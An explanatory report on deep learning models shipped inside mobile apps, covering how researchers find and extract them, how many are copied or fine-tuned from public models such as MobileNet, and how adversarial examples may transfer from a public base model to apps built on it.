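# How many deep learning models in mobile apps are fine-tuned from public models, and whether this creates shared weaknesses

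## Models inside phone apps and the public models they are built from

A deep learning model is a neural network with many layers. Each layer holds numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the network gives useful answers. Many phone apps contain such a model, for instance to identify a plant in a photograph or to read printed text. An *on-device model* is a trained network that the phone stores and runs itself, without a server. Developers often build these from a *public base model*, a pretrained network that anyone can download and adapt, such as Google's MobileNet. This raises the questions of how many models in app stores are derived from public ones, and whether unrelated apps built from the same public model share its weaknesses, so that an attack prepared on that model works against all of them. The main estimates of how many models are derived from public ones come from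 crawls of Google's Android store published in 2021 and 2022.

### Why apps run models on the phone

The alternative is to keep the model on a server. The app then sends each photograph or recording over the internet and waits for the answer. *Robustness of on-device Models* (Huang, Hu and Chen, 2021) lists the drawbacks as delay, bandwidth use, the high cost of server capacity, and private data leaving the phone. A model on the phone runs on the user's own hardware, so it avoids the round trip and works without a connection. Google's developer documentation also lists size and power consumption as constraints, which explain why models for phones tend to be small.

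The reasons have hardly changed since. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for on-device AI, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) again name privacy, speed and offline use. They give the example of a skin cancer app in which the user photographs a patch of skin, a local vision model processes the picture, and the app shows a prediction with a referral to a dermatologist. The range of models has changed, however. The survey points to the smaller models in Google's Gemma 4 family, which bring text generation and reasoning to the phone.

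Running the model locally makes it less secure, because the developer has to give a copy to every user, including any who are attackers.

### What an app package and a model file contain

An Android app comes as an APK, an archive that contains the compiled code, a manifest describing the app, and resource files such as images. iPhone apps come in a similar archive. The model is usually another file in the archive. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) unpacked APKs with the free tool Apktool, which restores the contents to nearly their original form, and then looked for files that followed the naming conventions for models.

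The most important part of a model file is the layer graph, which describes the operations the network performs, their order, and the shapes of the arrays they work on. The weights make up most of the file's size. Two files can have the same graph but entirely different weights, so that they perform the same kind of arithmetic but give different answers. The network outputs a row of numbers, so the app also needs a list of labels to match each number to a name, such as "melanoma". The labels may be inside the model file or beside it. Google's *Adding metadata to LiteRT models* explains that developers using Google's format can append them to the model as a ZIP archive. Labels show outsiders what the model is for and sometimes which dataset its developer trained it on.

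A model's file extension depends on its framework, the software library that loads and runs it. Apple's Core ML uses .mlmodel, ExecuTorch uses .pte, and Google's TensorFlow Lite, the focus of the Android studies, uses .tflite. Google renamed TensorFlow Lite to LiteRT in September 2024. According to the announcement, *TensorFlow Lite is now LiteRT* (2024), more than 100,000 apps on 2.7 billion devices used the framework, but this figure counts apps, not distinct models. The old packages still work, but Google adds new features only to LiteRT. The extension is still .tflite, so the new name does not affect methods that search for it.

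A .tflite file is made for running a model, not for training it further. Huang and Chen note that TensorFlow no longer has an official tool for converting such a file back into a trainable network. Someone who extracts the file can therefore read every weight but lack the usual means of computing an attack on the model.

### Transfer learning step by step

Transfer learning means using what a network learned on one task to help with another. It works well for images because the early layers of a network trained on a large and varied collection respond to edges, textures and similar features, which are useful for almost any picture. Only the last layers are specific to the original categories.

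Huang and Chen describe the procedure for a base model with *N* layers. The developer copies the first *N* − 1 layers, including their weights, and replaces the final layer, the classifier, with one that has outputs for the new categories. The developer then freezes the first *F* layers, so training doesn't change their weights, and trains the remaining *N* − *F* on examples from the new task. The layers kept from the base model are called the *backbone*.

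The value of *F* distinguishes two techniques. If *F* = *N* − 1, the developer trains only the new classifier, which is called *feature extraction*. If *F* is smaller, the developer also trains the last layers of the backbone, which is *fine-tuning* in the strict sense. Huang and Chen recommend feature extraction when the new task resembles the old one and the dataset is small, and fine-tuning when the tasks differ and there is more data. Both Android studies call a model "fine-tuned" even if its developer trained only the classifier, so their counts of fine-tuned models can include models made by feature extraction.

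For example, Huang and Chen count 156 layers in MobileNetV2, the second version of Google's network, and 154 without the classification part. They froze all 154 and trained only the new classifier. (The formula treats the classifier as one layer. There are actually two at the end, but the first only averages and has no weights to train.) Layer counts are comparable only within one study, because they depend on the counting convention. The paper that introduced the first MobileNet lists 28 layers, while Huang, Hu and Chen count 66 in the pretrained version.

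The developer followed a public TensorFlow tutorial, *Transfer learning and fine-tuning*, which shows how to train MobileNetV2 to tell cats from dogs. The base model was first trained on ImageNet, a research collection of 1.4 million pictures in 1,000 categories. The tutorial uses 2,000 pictures. The frozen backbone reduces each picture to 1,280 numbers, and the new classifier has one weight for each number plus a constant, which makes 1,281 trainable values. After ten passes through the pictures, the model is about 96% accurate. The tutorial gives the number of frozen weights as more than 8 million, which must be a mistake, because *MobileNetV2* (Sandler, Howard and colleagues, 2018) gives 3.4 million for the whole network, including the original classifier. Even by the lower figure, the developer has trained well under 0.1% of the finished model.

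Small teams often fine-tune a public model because they rarely have a million labelled pictures or the computers to process them. Transfer learning is usually used when a dataset is too small to train a full-scale model from scratch (fchollet, 2020, *Transfer learning & fine-tuning*).

Base models are also easy to find. At the time of the Android studies, the standard source was TensorFlow Hub, Google's repository of pretrained models, and both studies compared app models against it. Its contents are now on Kaggle Models, part of Google's data science platform. Google announced in *TensorFlow Hub is moving to Kaggle Models* that old links would redirect there from 15 November; the year, 2023, comes from a copy of the project's notes at Ecosyste.ms. Kaggle advertises more than 2,300 TensorFlow models from the old repository. MobileNetV2 is still the standard model for beginners, and Google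 offers it as the sample download in its LiteRT quickstart.

### What MobileNet was designed for

Image networks became more accurate through the 2010s largely by getting bigger, but phones could not run the big ones quickly. *MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes small networks designed to run with little delay on phones and embedded devices. They rely mainly on a form of convolution that needs less computation. Convolution slides a small window of weights across an image and computes a new value at each position.

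An ordinary convolution filters its input channels (at the first layer, the red, green and blue of a picture) and mixes them in the same step. MobileNet does this in two steps. A first layer filters each channel separately, and a second combines the results without looking at neighbouring pixels. For a window *k* pixels wide and *c* output channels, the two steps together cost

1/*c* + 1/*k*²

of the original computation. MobileNet's window is three pixels wide, so the second term is one ninth, and the saving comes to a factor of eight or nine. Howard and colleagues built the same network both ways to see what the saving cost in accuracy. With ordinary convolutions it had 29.3 million weights and classified 71.7% of ImageNet test pictures correctly. The cheap version had 4.2 million and reached 70.6%.

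MobileNetV2 keeps this idea but changes the shape of the building block. Each block takes in a narrow set of channels, widens it (usually sixfold), filters it and narrows it again. The large arrays exist only briefly inside the block, so they need little memory. The standard version uses about 300 million multiply-and-add operations per picture, compared with 569 million for its predecessor.

MobileNet is a family of networks. Developers who need an even smaller network can use a setting called the width multiplier, which thins every layer by the same proportion. Howard and colleagues point out that each reduced network must be trained from scratch. Two apps can therefore both use "MobileNet" without sharing any weights.

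### Four grades of relation

An app's model can stand in any of four relations to a public one.

| Relation | Structure in common | Weights in common | What the developer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Everything | Everything | Nothing |
| Feature extraction | All but the classifier | All but the classifier | The new classifier |
| Fine-tuning of deeper layers | All but the classifier | The frozen layers; the others started from the public weights | The classifier and some or all layers before it |
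| Same architecture, trained from scratch | All, or all but the classifier | None | Every layer |

Only the first three inherit weights. A developer who trains the published MobileNet design from random starting values reuses its architecture but none of what Google's model learned in training. This distinction is the most important one for shared weaknesses, because the flaws an attacker exploits depend on what a network has learned as well as on how its layers fit together.

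Models made by feature extraction are the easiest to trace to a public model. Huang, Hu and Chen found that an app that identifies Pokémon and another that classifies skin cancers both use Google's MobileNetV2 with a new classification layer at the end. The apps are unrelated, but they process a picture in almost exactly the same way until the last step.

The third and fourth grades are harder to tell apart from outside. If a developer fine-tunes every layer (*F* = 0), each weight starts at its public value and then changes, perhaps only slightly. The finished model may have no layer identical to the public model's, so a search for identical weights would miss the connection. A search for identical structure cannot distinguish the fine-tuned model from one that its developer trained from scratch. Any count of fine-tuned models therefore has to compromise between missing some of them and including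 models trained from scratch.

### Adversarial examples, surrogates and transfer

The weakness at issue is a particular one. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misreads it while a person notices nothing. A simple recipe, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, computes one as

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the original picture, *y* its correct label and θ the model's weights. The loss *J* measures how wrong the model's answer is. Its gradient ∇ₓ*J* gives the direction in which changing each pixel would make the answer worse. The method uses only the sign of the gradient, plus or minus, and changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. The weights stay fixed, unlike in training, which uses gradients to adjust them and reduce the error. Other methods take many small steps instead of one, or search for the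 smallest change that makes the model answer wrongly.

The formula contains θ, so the attacker needs a model whose gradients they can compute. They can't access a model on a server, and a .tflite file, as explained above, is readable but awkward to use. Attackers usually get around this with a *surrogate*, a model they hold and use in place of the target to compute adversarial examples. If the app's model was built from a public one, the obvious surrogate is that public model, which anyone can download in trainable form. Huang, Hu and Chen used the public model directly. To bring the surrogate closer to its target, Huang and Chen retrained the public model as a two-way classifier for the category under attack, freezing the same layers as the app's developer had. The 2026 survey also lists attacks that reconstruct gradients from the extracted file, which don't require knowing where the model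 came from.

*Transfer* is the success, against one model, of an adversarial example computed on another. There is good reason to expect it between a base model and its descendants, because if the frozen layers are identical, a disturbance that distorts their output in one model distorts it equally in the other. The effect on the final prediction is less certain, since the new classifier has different weights and categories, and retrained layers may weaken the effect further. Transfer therefore has to be measured, as the share of altered pictures that the target model gets wrong. Some altered pictures also fool networks unrelated to the model they were computed on, so for comparison Huang, Hu and Chen ran each attack twice, once from the public model most similar to the app's and once from a public model picked at random.

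## How surveys find models in apps, and what they have counted

To find out which public model a developer started from, researchers first need the model file from the developer's app. Several research teams have collected model files from thousands of apps in much the same way. They choose and download apps, unpack them, look for the libraries that run neural networks and then for the model files, and test whether each file works. They miss some models at every step, mainly those that are encrypted, delivered separately from the app, or built with unusual software. Later comparisons with public models therefore cover the models that are easiest to obtain.

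### Choosing and downloading the apps

Google Play held about 2.9 million apps in 2021, too many for most teams to download, and the choice of apps affects a survey's result more than any later step. *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) covered the 500 most downloaded free apps in each of the store's 33 categories, a total of 16,500, collected in June 2018 and again in September. *Smart at what cost?* (Almeida, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2021) used nearly the same method in February 2020 and April 2021. The study left out paid apps because of the cost, and its later crawl covered about 0.6% of the store.

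*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) covered apps that Google Play labelled as new or trending, and recently updated apps from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. Huang, Hu and Chen downloaded about 63,000 apps from Google Play categories related to images, such as photography or medicine, as did Huang and Chen in a later study.

The files an app store delivers can also depend on the user's account and phone. Almeida and colleagues used a British account linked to a Samsung S10. They then downloaded the apps again as if from a phone three years older, to check whether developers send different models to weaker phones. They found no sign that developers do.

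iPhone apps are harder to collect, because Apple does not hand app files to outsiders. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, wrote scripts that log in with an Apple account and download free apps to an emulated iPhone, as a user would. They then extracted the files from each app and searched them for models.

### Recognising the software that runs a model

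Neural networks need fast arithmetic, so apps usually run them through a native library, which is code compiled for the phone's processor. Compilation removes most of what a person could read, but fixed text strings survive in the file's read-only data section. Xu and colleagues searched this section for strings typical of each framework. A library containing "TF_AllocateTensor", for instance, uses TensorFlow. For frameworks that work only through Java, they converted the app's code into a readable form and looked for class and method names.

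Their list covered 16 frameworks. To catch developers who had written their own software, they also searched for general terms such as "convolution" and "lstm", then checked the results by hand. Of the 211 deep learning apps they found in September 2018, 34 (about one in six) used no framework on the list, so searching for the frameworks alone would have missed them.

Sun and colleagues used a similar dictionary of keywords and tested their tool on 219 apps with machine learning and 219 without. It produced no false positives but missed 30 of the machine learning apps, all of which used frameworks that were not in the dictionary. The paper reports a false negative rate of 6.8%, which is 30 out of all 438 apps. The usual definition divides by only the 219 apps with machine learning, which gives 13.7%.

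The error matters more for judging the tool than for the overall count. A separate check of 100 apps that the tool had flagged in the full crawl found three that did not use machine learning. If both error rates hold for the whole crawl, it contained about 1,650 machine learning apps (3.5% of the sample) instead of the 1,468 counted (3.1%).

*An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications* (2022), which first appeared as *AI-driven Mobile Apps: an Explorative Study*, reports the largest search of this kind. Li, Dang and colleagues scanned 7,259,232 Android apps from AndroZoo, a research archive of app packages, for keywords and flagged 56,682 as AI apps. The scan took two months on 96 processor threads. The count includes apps that send data to a cloud service and apps that use older methods such as decision trees, so it is not a count of on-device deep learning models.

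In a test on 450 apps, the tool missed 37 of 225 AI apps, or 16%, and again had no false positives. Li and colleagues had deliberately dropped ambiguous keywords such as .prototxt, a file extension that AI frameworks share with ordinary configuration files. The real miss rate is probably higher, because some of the keywords and all of the test apps came from the earlier work of Xu, Sun and their colleagues. An app that used a framework those teams had overlooked was unlikely to be in the test.

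A later comparison supports this suspicion. Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAID*, ran Li's tool and their own on 3,819 apps released between 2019 and 2023 whose store descriptions suggested AI. Their tool gives the names of an app's software components to a language model, GPT-3.5, and asks what each is for. Li's tool flagged 603 apps and theirs flagged 1,366, which is 127% more, although the abstract gives the gain as 242%. They checked 86 of the apps that only their tool had flagged and confirmed 83.

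However, some of those extra apps call OpenAI's service over the internet, which doesn't require a model on the phone. The tool can also miss apps whose only sign of AI is a model file, as it did with four apps containing .model files in an earlier test of 382 apps. So a method that is better at finding AI in general may not be better at finding on-device models.

Even a correctly identified framework is only indirect evidence of a model. Xu and colleagues could extract models from only 71 of the 211 apps in their September crawl. The other apps either had well-hidden models or fetched them from the internet. Of the 176 files extracted, they could analyse 98, from 42 apps.

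### Finding and testing the model files

The simplest way to find a model is by its file extension. Hu and colleagues compiled the extensions used by 15 frameworks that run on iPhones and searched unpacked apps for them. Huang, Hu and Chen looked only for files that follow TensorFlow Lite's naming conventions, as did Huang and Chen.

Many developers ignore the naming conventions for model files. When Sun and colleagues checked 100 machine learning apps by hand, 24 followed no clear naming scheme. Some TensorFlow Lite models ended in .tfl or .lite instead of .tflite, and one type of file was named "3_class_model", with no extension. In the Google Play part of their crawl, the most common extension among model files was .bin, with 318 cases, compared with 83 for .tflite. Programmers use .bin for all kinds of data, so searching for that extension alone would also return many files that aren't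 models.

They therefore accepted a file if either its ending or its folder suggested a model, so an oddly named file in a folder called "models" would count. They then discarded files of 8 KB or less, files with endings unlikely for a model (such as .jpg), and files from apps without a machine learning library. They inspected 100 of the remaining files from Google Play, of which 97 were models, and 100 from the Chinese stores, of which 91 were. This check doesn't measure how many model files the search missed.

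A binary signature is firmer evidence than a file name. Many file formats begin with a fixed marker, which in a TensorFlow Lite model is the text "TFL3". Almeida and colleagues first compared file names with a list of 69 known formats, then opened each candidate and checked for the right marker. This excludes files that only share a model format's extension, but it still misses models whose extension is not on the list, because those files are never opened.

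The last test is to run the model. Three studies (Huang, Hu and Chen; Huang and Chen; Hu and colleagues) loaded each file, fed it random data and discarded any that produced no prediction. This removes damaged files and files of the wrong type. It may also remove some working models, since developers can add custom operations that the standard software does not support. Xu and colleagues found five models with such custom layers.

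An app can contain a working model file that its users never get to use, so a count of model files can include features that developers have abandoned or that no longer work. *Towards Real Smart Apps* (2023), a study of how people interact with AI features on phones, identified 335 Android apps by their model files. The researchers then installed the apps by hand, removed unusable ones and kept 176.

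### Encrypted models

Encryption defeats these checks, because an encrypted file has no recognisable marker and will not load. To tell encrypted models from files that are unreadable for other reasons, Sun and colleagues measured entropy, which expresses how evenly a file uses the 256 possible values of a byte:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of bytes with the value *i*. Scores range from 0, for a file that repeats a single byte value, to 8, for a file that uses all 256 values equally often. Encryption makes the bytes look random, so encrypted files score very close to 8. Unencrypted model files from 360 Mobile Assistant typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Compressed files can also score high, but the team excluded them by file type.

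They set the threshold for encryption at 7.99. This is strict, because 7.99 was the average for the only ten encrypted files they had sampled, and some of those presumably scored lower. Even 8 KB of random bytes would typically measure about 7.98, because the 256 possible byte values don't appear equally often in such a short file. The tool accepts files just above that size, so it may count some small encrypted models as unprotected.

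By this test, 59% of the 1,468 machine learning apps encrypted their models. The other 602 stored them in readable form. The paper also states that 77% of individual models were unprotected, but its counts, 4,254 out of 6,522, give 65%. On the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant, 66% of machine learning apps used encrypted models, compared with 26% on Google Play. Surveys that depend on readable files therefore miss a much smaller share of apps on Google Play than they would in China.

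Xu and colleagues reported a lower figure for 2018, 19% of models. Their method treats a file as encrypted if the framework's software cannot parse it. Sun and colleagues object that parsing can also fail when, for example, the developer uses a custom format or the researchers lack the right parser.

Encrypted models can still be recovered, because the phone has to decrypt them before running them. Sun and colleagues ran apps with protected models and copied the decrypted versions out of memory, reporting success with 66% of these apps. This method requires running each app and triggering the feature that uses the model. The studies that search for fine-tuned models use only the files stored in the app package.

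### Models that are not in the package

An app can also download its model after installation. This keeps the initial download small and lets the developer replace the model without updating the app. Researchers would have to run tens of thousands of apps to observe these downloads directly, and find the feature that starts the download in each. Sun and colleagues instead counted apps that had a machine learning library but no model. They found 109 such apps. Of these, 45 were in the American market, where they also found 178 apps with models.

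The count of 109 apps is a minimum, because it would not include an app that contains one model and downloads three others. It also gives no information about what the missing models do or where they came from.

Almeida and colleagues also downloaded the expansion files and on-demand components that Google Play delivers for the apps in their sample, and found no models in them. In April 2021 they found 377 apps with frameworks, 342 of which had models they could read. The other 35, or 9%, had models that were encrypted, disguised or downloaded separately. Fourteen months earlier, 71 of 236 apps, or 30%, had frameworks but no readable models. The team could not trace files that an app fetches from the developer's own server.

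### What the surveys counted

The table gives the main counts. Where the date of a crawl is unknown, it shows when the paper appeared.

| Survey | Date | Store | Apps chosen | Apps examined | Apps found | Models found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | September 2018 | Google Play | Top 500 free apps in each of 33 categories | 16,500 | 211 (1.3%) | 176, from 71 apps |
| Sun and colleagues | Published 2020 | Google Play and two Chinese stores | New, trending or recently updated | 46,753 | 1,468 (3.1%) | 6,522 |
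| Almeida and colleagues | February 2020 | Google Play | Up to 500 top free apps per category | 16,964 | 165 (1.0%) | 821 |
| Almeida and colleagues | April 2021 | Google Play | Up to 500 top free apps per category | 16,653 | 342 (2.1%) | 1,666 |
| Huang, Hu and Chen | Published January 2021 | Google Play | Image-related categories | 62,822 | 101 (0.2%) | 267, TensorFlow Lite only |
| Huang and Chen | Published April 2022 | Google Play | Image-related categories | 63,112 | 394 (0.6%) | 1,345, TensorFlow Lite only |
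| Hu and colleagues | Up to September 2022 | Apple App Store | Top free apps, keyword finds and counterparts of Android apps with models | 2,907 | 334 (11.5%) | 1,883 |

Deng and colleagues (2022) worked from another large crawl, of 62,583 Android apps, which they used to study attacks on models.

"Apps found" means apps that use deep learning software in the row for Xu and colleagues, and apps with model files in the other rows. The model totals count files rather than distinct models, so a file that appears in fifty apps counts fifty times.

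A few apps can add many models to these totals. Half of the iPhone apps with models had no more than two, but the photo editor Facetune2 had 160. Facetune2 and two other photo and video apps, Gradient and Video Star, account for 306 of the 1,883 models, or 16%. The share of models with a given trait may therefore differ considerably from the share of apps with such models.

### Why the percentages differ so much

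The share of apps found to contain deep learning models ranges from 0.2% to 11.5% across surveys, mostly because the samples differ. Popular apps are more likely to contain models. In the crawl by Xu and colleagues, deep learning apps had a median of 5 million downloads, compared with 100,000 for other apps. Deep learning apps made up 1.3% of the apps but 11.9% of all downloads. A sample taken from the top charts therefore overstates how common models are in the store as a whole, though it may describe fairly well what people have on their phones.

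The crawls of image-related categories found the lowest shares of apps with models, even though most on-device models process images. One reason is that they counted only TensorFlow Lite, which just 31 of the 211 apps in the 2018 crawl used. Another is that they covered about 63,000 apps from only some of the store's categories, so they must have reached far below the top charts, into apps with few users and simple functions.

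Sun and colleagues found models in 3.1% of apps overall, a share raised by the Chinese stores. Their tool found models in 1.4% of the apps from Google Play, 3.6% of those from 360 Mobile Assistant and 7.3% of those from Tencent My App. The overall share mainly reflects 360 Mobile Assistant, which supplied two thirds of the apps. The stores differed most in business apps, with models in 296 of 2,450 on 360 Mobile Assistant and 2 of 404 on Google Play.

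The iPhone share is high partly because the team looked for apps with models. Hu and colleagues assembled their sample in three ways:

- They took 2,312 top free apps, of which 190 (8.2%) had models.
- They searched the store for 16 typical uses of deep learning, such as text recognition, and chose 205 apps with these features. Of these, 40 (19.5%) had models.
- They added 390 iPhone versions of Android apps that were known to have models, and found models in 104 (26.7%).

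Only the first group resembles a top-chart sample, and it still differs from the Android crawls. It contains about 90 apps per category, while Almeida and colleagues took up to 500, so it stays nearer the top of the charts. It is also more than a year newer. The gap between 8.2% and 2.1% therefore does not prove that iPhone developers use on-device models four times as often as Android developers.

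In the third group, nearly three quarters of the apps with a model on Android had none that Hu and colleagues could find on the iPhone. When they examined pairs of apps more closely, they found that some developers had dropped the feature on one platform, moved it to a server or disguised the model. A count on one platform is therefore a poor estimate of the count on the other, even for the same apps.

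The AndroZoo scan comes closest to an estimate for the whole of Google Play. It flagged 0.8% of all apps, most of them from Google Play, and that figure includes cloud services. However, the scan mixes apps from many years, and its keywords miss many AI apps. It flagged 7.3% of finance apps and 4.8% of photography apps, but only 0.2% of dating apps. One provider of food-ordering apps, Delivery Direto by Kekanto, accounts for 353 of the flagged apps, so a large number of apps can reflect a single developer's decision.

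The best figure for popular free apps on Google Play is from April 2021, when about 2% contained a model that researchers could read.

### Which frameworks developers use

Almeida and colleagues attributed 1,436 of the 1,666 models in that crawl, or 86%, to TensorFlow Lite. Caffe, an older framework that its developers had replaced in 2017, still accounted for 11%, and ncnn, from the Chinese company Tencent, for 3%. Only five models used full TensorFlow, which is designed for larger computers. On these figures, a study that covers only TensorFlow Lite includes most of the readable models in popular Google Play apps.

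A survey that counted only TensorFlow Lite models would miss most of the models in iPhone apps. Among the 1,744 iPhone models whose framework Hu and colleagues could confirm, 36.6% used Apple's Core ML, 22.9% used TensorFlow Lite and 19.2% used TensorFlow. Core ML makes it hard for outsiders to extract the trained weights, so researchers can count Core ML models more easily than they can compare them with public ones.

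The same study's figures for the Android versions of its apps differ sharply from the 86%. Of 1,642 Android models, it classes 48% as TensorFlow and only 21% as TensorFlow Lite. These apps were not sampled from the top charts, and the two teams identified models differently, one by file ending and a test run, the other by file ending and signature. Neither difference obviously explains why one team found 789 TensorFlow models and the other found five. TensorFlow Lite's dominance is therefore well supported for one large sample of popular apps, but not for Android in general.

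The results differ in China, where Sun and colleagues found 872 uses of liveness detection, which checks that the camera sees a living person and not a photograph. Of these, 392 relied on Caffe or its successors, 349 on Parrots (a framework from the Chinese company SenseTime) and nine on TensorFlow Lite. Companies such as SenseTime sell complete packages that include the model, so many developers there get a model without visiting a public repository. Results from Google Play are therefore a poor guide to these apps.

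### What the models do

In every survey, most on-device models work with images. In 2018, Xu and colleagues classified the apps by hand and counted 149 that processed images, 26 that processed text and 24 that processed sound. Photo beautification was the most common use, in 97 apps. In 2021, Almeida and colleagues identified the purpose of 1,531 models, and 1,495 dealt with images. Hu and colleagues examined 420 models from a random fifth of the iPhone apps in their survey and found that 332 (79%) were for images. Liu and colleagues put the share at 55%, but they counted software components of all kinds, and only 6% of those were model files.

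Most of the image models in the April 2021 crawl perform one of a few tasks. More than half detect objects, which means finding them in a picture and marking their position. Most of the rest detect faces, trace contours or read text. Many different apps can use the same model for these tasks without changing it. For example, a shopping app and a banking app can both read a card number with the same network.

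Only seven of the 1,495 models in that crawl did plain image classification, which assigns a picture to one of several categories. The share was higher on iPhones, at 46 of 420. The plant and skin cancer apps usually used to illustrate fine-tuning are classifiers, so they represent a small part of what the surveys found. Most models perform general tasks for which a developer may not need to train anything.

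### Growth over time

In the three months between the two crawls by Xu and colleagues, the number of deep learning apps rose 27%, from 166 to 211. Almost all of the increase came from apps that appeared in both crawls, rather than from changes in which apps were in the charts. Of these 11,710 apps, 48 had added deep learning and five had removed it, which raised the total among them from 147 to 190. The number of apps using TensorFlow Lite, then less than a year old, rose from 12 to 31.

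Almeida and colleagues found that the number of models doubled between their two crawls, from 821 to 1,666, while the number of apps with models rose from 165 to 342. They describe the interval as 12 months, but it was nearly 14. The number of apps with deep learning frameworks grew by only 60%, from 236 to 377. They could read the models in a larger share of these apps in the 2021 crawl, so part of the doubling reflects better access to models rather than wider use of them.

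The new models appeared mostly in communication apps, which overtook photography apps, and finance apps also gained many. Almeida and colleagues suggest the pandemic was a cause, because banks that used to check customers' identity in person needed software that could recognise faces and identity cards. If they are right, some of the growth came from unusual circumstances and may not have continued at the same rate.

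The share of popular Google Play apps with deep learning frameworks is the most consistent measure over time, because both teams used similar samples and searched libraries for the same kinds of strings. The share rose from 1.3% in September 2018 to 1.4% in February 2020 and 2.3% in April 2021. The ninefold increase suggested by Almeida and colleagues' comparison of the 176 models from 2018 with their own 1,666 is misleading, because the earlier team could extract models from only a third of its deep learning apps and supported far fewer file formats.

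The AndroZoo scan shows a similar pattern over more years. Li and colleagues found that the share of AI apps among each year's releases grew slowly from 2010 to 2018, then rose steeply until 2021.

The series is harder to extend beyond that point. Hu and colleagues report models in 423 of 26,346 Android apps, or 1.6%, but do not explain how they chose the apps. The 2025 study by Liu and colleagues covers apps released up to 2023, but all were chosen because their descriptions suggested AI, so it cannot show how common AI is in the store.

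Models have changed in ways that make the old survey methods less suitable. The iPhone models that Hu and colleagues collected averaged 0.45 MB. *Less Is More* (2026) describes the development of a mobile app that offers two language models, of 614 MB and 2,583 MB. When Almeida and colleagues did their survey, an Android package could hold at most 100 MB, so searching packages alone would not find models this large. Such a search also misses models that come with the phone, such as the 320 model files that *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) counted in iOS 26.1.

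## Identical model files in many apps

Most model files that surveys have found in apps are exact copies of other files in the same survey. The developers usually got the same finished model from the same supplier, often as part of a larger piece of software, rather than fine-tuning it or taking it from one another. In Huang and Chen's crawl, unmodified Google files outnumbered fine-tuned models by twenty to one.

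### How a hash reveals a copy

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Almeida and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both used MD5, which produces 128 bits. The same bytes always give the same hash, while changing a single byte gives a completely different one. Researchers can therefore hash each file once and look for repeated values. For *n* different files, the probability that any two have the same hash by accident is about

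*n*² / 2¹²⁹

For 1,666 files, this is below one in 10³². (Someone could construct two different files with the same MD5 hash on purpose, but app developers have no reason to.)

Two files with the same hash are therefore almost certainly copies, but files with different hashes may still contain the same model. A developer who appends a list of labels to a .tflite file or converts the model to another format changes the hash without affecting the network inside. Huang, Hu and Chen avoided this problem by comparing models layer by layer, and counted two as identical only if their structure and all their weights matched. Their method works only on files that researchers can read, whereas hashing also works on encrypted files if the supplier encrypted every copy with the same key.

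### How many files are copies

| Study | Files compared | How the researchers recognised copies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Hu and Chen | 267 Android models | Same structure and weights | 182 (68%) were Google Mobile Vision files |
| Huang and Chen | 1,345 Android models | Unmodified Google Mobile Vision files | 1,120 (83%) |
| Almeida and colleagues | 1,666 Android models | MD5 hash of model and weights | Only 318 (19%) were unique |
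| Sun and colleagues | Encrypted Android models only | MD5 hash | Only 22% were unique |

Google Mobile Vision was a kit for detecting faces, barcodes and text. Apart from its 182 files, Huang, Hu and Chen found only seven pairs of identical models, with the two copies in different apps: four pairs of image classifiers, two of object detectors and one of face detectors. They suggest that in each case the two developers used the same public model, or that one took the other's.

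The same paper reports that 213 of the 267 models had the same weights as at least one other model. The Mobile Vision files and the seven pairs account for 196 of these. The other 17 may match another model's weights without matching its entire structure. For example, a model in a Google photo app matched one in an unrelated GIF app except for one additional layer.

In the later crawl by Huang and Chen, Mobile Vision files made up 83% of the model files. They were the only models in 280 of the 394 apps with models (71%). Between 280 and 394 apps must therefore have contained Mobile Vision files, with an average of three or four files each. Huang and Chen found only 56 fine-tuned models, in 53 apps.

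These two studies share authors and methods, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Almeida and colleagues used a different sample and different tools, and also found mostly copies. Their paper doesn't define "unique". It probably refers to distinct files, because the next step of the analysis covers what remains after "excluding duplicate models". In that case, each distinct file appeared five times on average. If "unique" instead means files with no duplicate, each of the other 1,348 files had at least one. Either way, at least 81% of the files were identical to another file in the crawl.

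The crawl from February 2020 contained 821 models, of which 129 were unique. By April 2021 the total had doubled, and the number of unique models had grown about two and a half times. The models in popular apps had become slightly more varied, but most were still copies.

Among the repeated models, the most popular object detector was FSSD, and BlazeFace, a small network for finding faces, was also very common. Almeida and colleagues found such ready-made models even in Google's own apps, including Gallery Go and Arts & Culture. However, their count doesn't distinguish copies in unrelated apps from copies in several apps by one company.

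Partial copying was much rarer. After the team removed duplicates, only 9% of the remaining models shared at least a fifth of their weights with another model. This comparison misses fully retrained models, but the result matches the other studies' finding that when developers reuse a model in an app, they usually copy the whole model unchanged.

### How the same file gets into many apps

For a developer who wants an app to scan barcodes, adding a supplier's kit is easier than looking for a neural network. A kit is a package of ready-made code that includes any models it needs. Google introduced its current kit, ML Kit, in May 2018, and it replaced Mobile Vision. According to Google's *Scan barcodes with ML Kit on Android*, the developer adds one line to the app's build settings, giving the name and version of the barcode scanner. The build software then puts the model into the app package,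 so the developer never has to choose a network or find out how Google trained it.

One kit can add several files to an app. In 2020 a programmer posting as Luke reported that including ML Kit's face detection in an app added a folder called "models", which held about 16 MB of files in four formats. This would explain why Huang and Chen found three or four Google files per app. Some of those files may have come from ML Kit rather than Mobile Vision, because the two perform the same tasks and Huang and Chen don't distinguish between them.

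The models that Almeida and colleagues classified by task show a similar pattern, with 197 face detectors and 192 contour detectors. These counts may be so close because one kit usually supplied both models. ML Kit, for example, offers face detection and face contours together.

VentureBeat reported in 2020, citing Google, that more than 25,000 Android and iPhone apps already used ML Kit. The surveys each found at most a few hundred Google Play apps with models, so they covered only a small part of the apps that used ML Kit.

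Kits can also depend on other kits, so a developer may receive a model indirectly. Anyline's *Google ML Kit Dependency*, an instruction page for users of a commercial scanning kit, explains how to check a finished app for ML Kit code. Other suppliers still let developers put models inside the app. PackageX's *Release Notes* (2026) describe an October update to another scanning kit that adds a function for models "shipped inside the app".

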